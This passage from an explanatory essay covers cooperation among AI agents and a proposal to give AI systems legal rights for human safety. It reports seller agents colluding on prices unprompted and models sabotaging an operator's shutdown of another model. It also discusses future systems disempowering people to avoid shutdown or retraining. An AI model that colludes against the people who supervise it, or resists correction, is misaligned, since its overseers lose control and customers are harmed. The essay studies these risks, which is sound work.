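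The evidence on punishment is also mixed. Penalties helped in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, but less than a mediator did. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let agents punish free-riders in a game about paying for a shared benefit, and found that models built for extended reasoning tended to free-ride. But reasoning helped Rehm's agents and one of the three models that shared the energy store, so greater capability may make agents better or worse at cooperating, depending on the game.

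### When cooperation is collusion

Agents that learn to hold back together may harm others by doing so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of AI agents acting as sellers, one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and the other by Lin and three colleagues. The agents could collude or divide up a market without being told to.

Suppose two agents sell a product that costs $10 to make. When they compete, the price is $11 and 100 customers buy. If both charge $15, only 60 customers buy, but the sellers' combined profit rises from $100 to $300. Those 60 customers pay $240 more in total, and the other 40 go without. The sellers have escaped a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers lose more than the sellers gain.

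Messages, contracts and a good memory for past behavior can help agents preserve a fish stock or keep prices high. A test that adds up only the players' payoffs would count the high prices as a success. A designer has to ask who loses from the agents' restraint before strengthening their cooperation. Antitrust enforcers would also find it harder to prove an agreement when two programs have settled on a high price without discussing it.

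Agents could also cooperate against the people who supervise them. Rehm cites work by Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model when doing so had no downside for them. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another relies on the monitor not to do this.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the incentives that people and AI systems face in dealing with each other. They consider future systems that can plan over long periods and pursue goals that people don't share. Current law would let people switch off such a system, retrain it or take everything it produces. A system that expected this would have reason to disempower people first, and people who expected that would have reason to act before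 the system did. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Trade would then give both sides a continuing income that a conflict would destroy. Property rights matter because a payment is worth little if people can take it back. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety, because it gives an AI system nothing to gain from dealing with people. The argument rests on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

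The table illustrates the reasoning with made-up numbers, which are the same for each side.

| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful, without trade** | 3 | 0 |
| **Stay peaceful, with trade** | 5 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If trade brings each side 0.2 a year for as long as peace lasts, and each side values each year at 0.9 times the year before, the trade is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2. This raises the value of peace from 3 to 5. Peace is then the better reply to peace, but attacking is still the better reply to an attack. The game is now a stag hunt, and staying peaceful is the better choice only for a side that is more than 50 percent sure the other will do the same. If trade brought 0.4 a year, the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

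Small, repeated deals suit this purpose better than a single large one. A promise never to attack is hard to believe when no court could enforce it after a successful attack. A deal to do a week's work for a week's pay puts little at risk, and each side can stop if the other cheats.

The arrangement depends on AI systems continuing to need people. Comparative advantage gives some reason to think they would, because even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving to others the tasks where that advantage is smallest. But an AI system might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use than by trading with them. It might also expect to need people for only a few more years. If that lowered the weight it gives the next year to 0.5, the trade in the example would be worth 0.4 instead of 2, and attacking would again be better.

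Property could also make an attack more likely to succeed. An AI system with money could rent computing power, hire people and pay for political influence. If its wealth raised the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent from 4 to 6, the same trade would no longer keep the peace. Limiting what such systems could own would reduce this danger, but it would also give them less to lose.

It is also unclear who would hold the rights. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and a court would have to decide whether they share one bank account and whether all of them owe damages when one breaks a contract. The developer can also retrain the model to pursue different goals, so an AI system would have little reason to trust a contract with the developer. People would also have little reason to trust rights that a later legislature could repeal.

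The experiments also raise doubt about whether AI systems would respond as the argument requires. Huynh and colleagues' agents often paid when paying gained them nothing, and one added sentence changed how Rehm's agents voted on their own expulsion. These results don't refute Salib and Goldstein, who are writing about more capable systems with steadier goals. But before relying on a particular system's earnings to keep it peaceful, people would need evidence that it valued what it earned.

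Developers would also have to give up some of the income from their models. If only one company granted the rights, that would be another case of unilateral restraint, unless better treatment made its systems more productive. A legislature would therefore probably have to require all developers to grant the rights at the same time.
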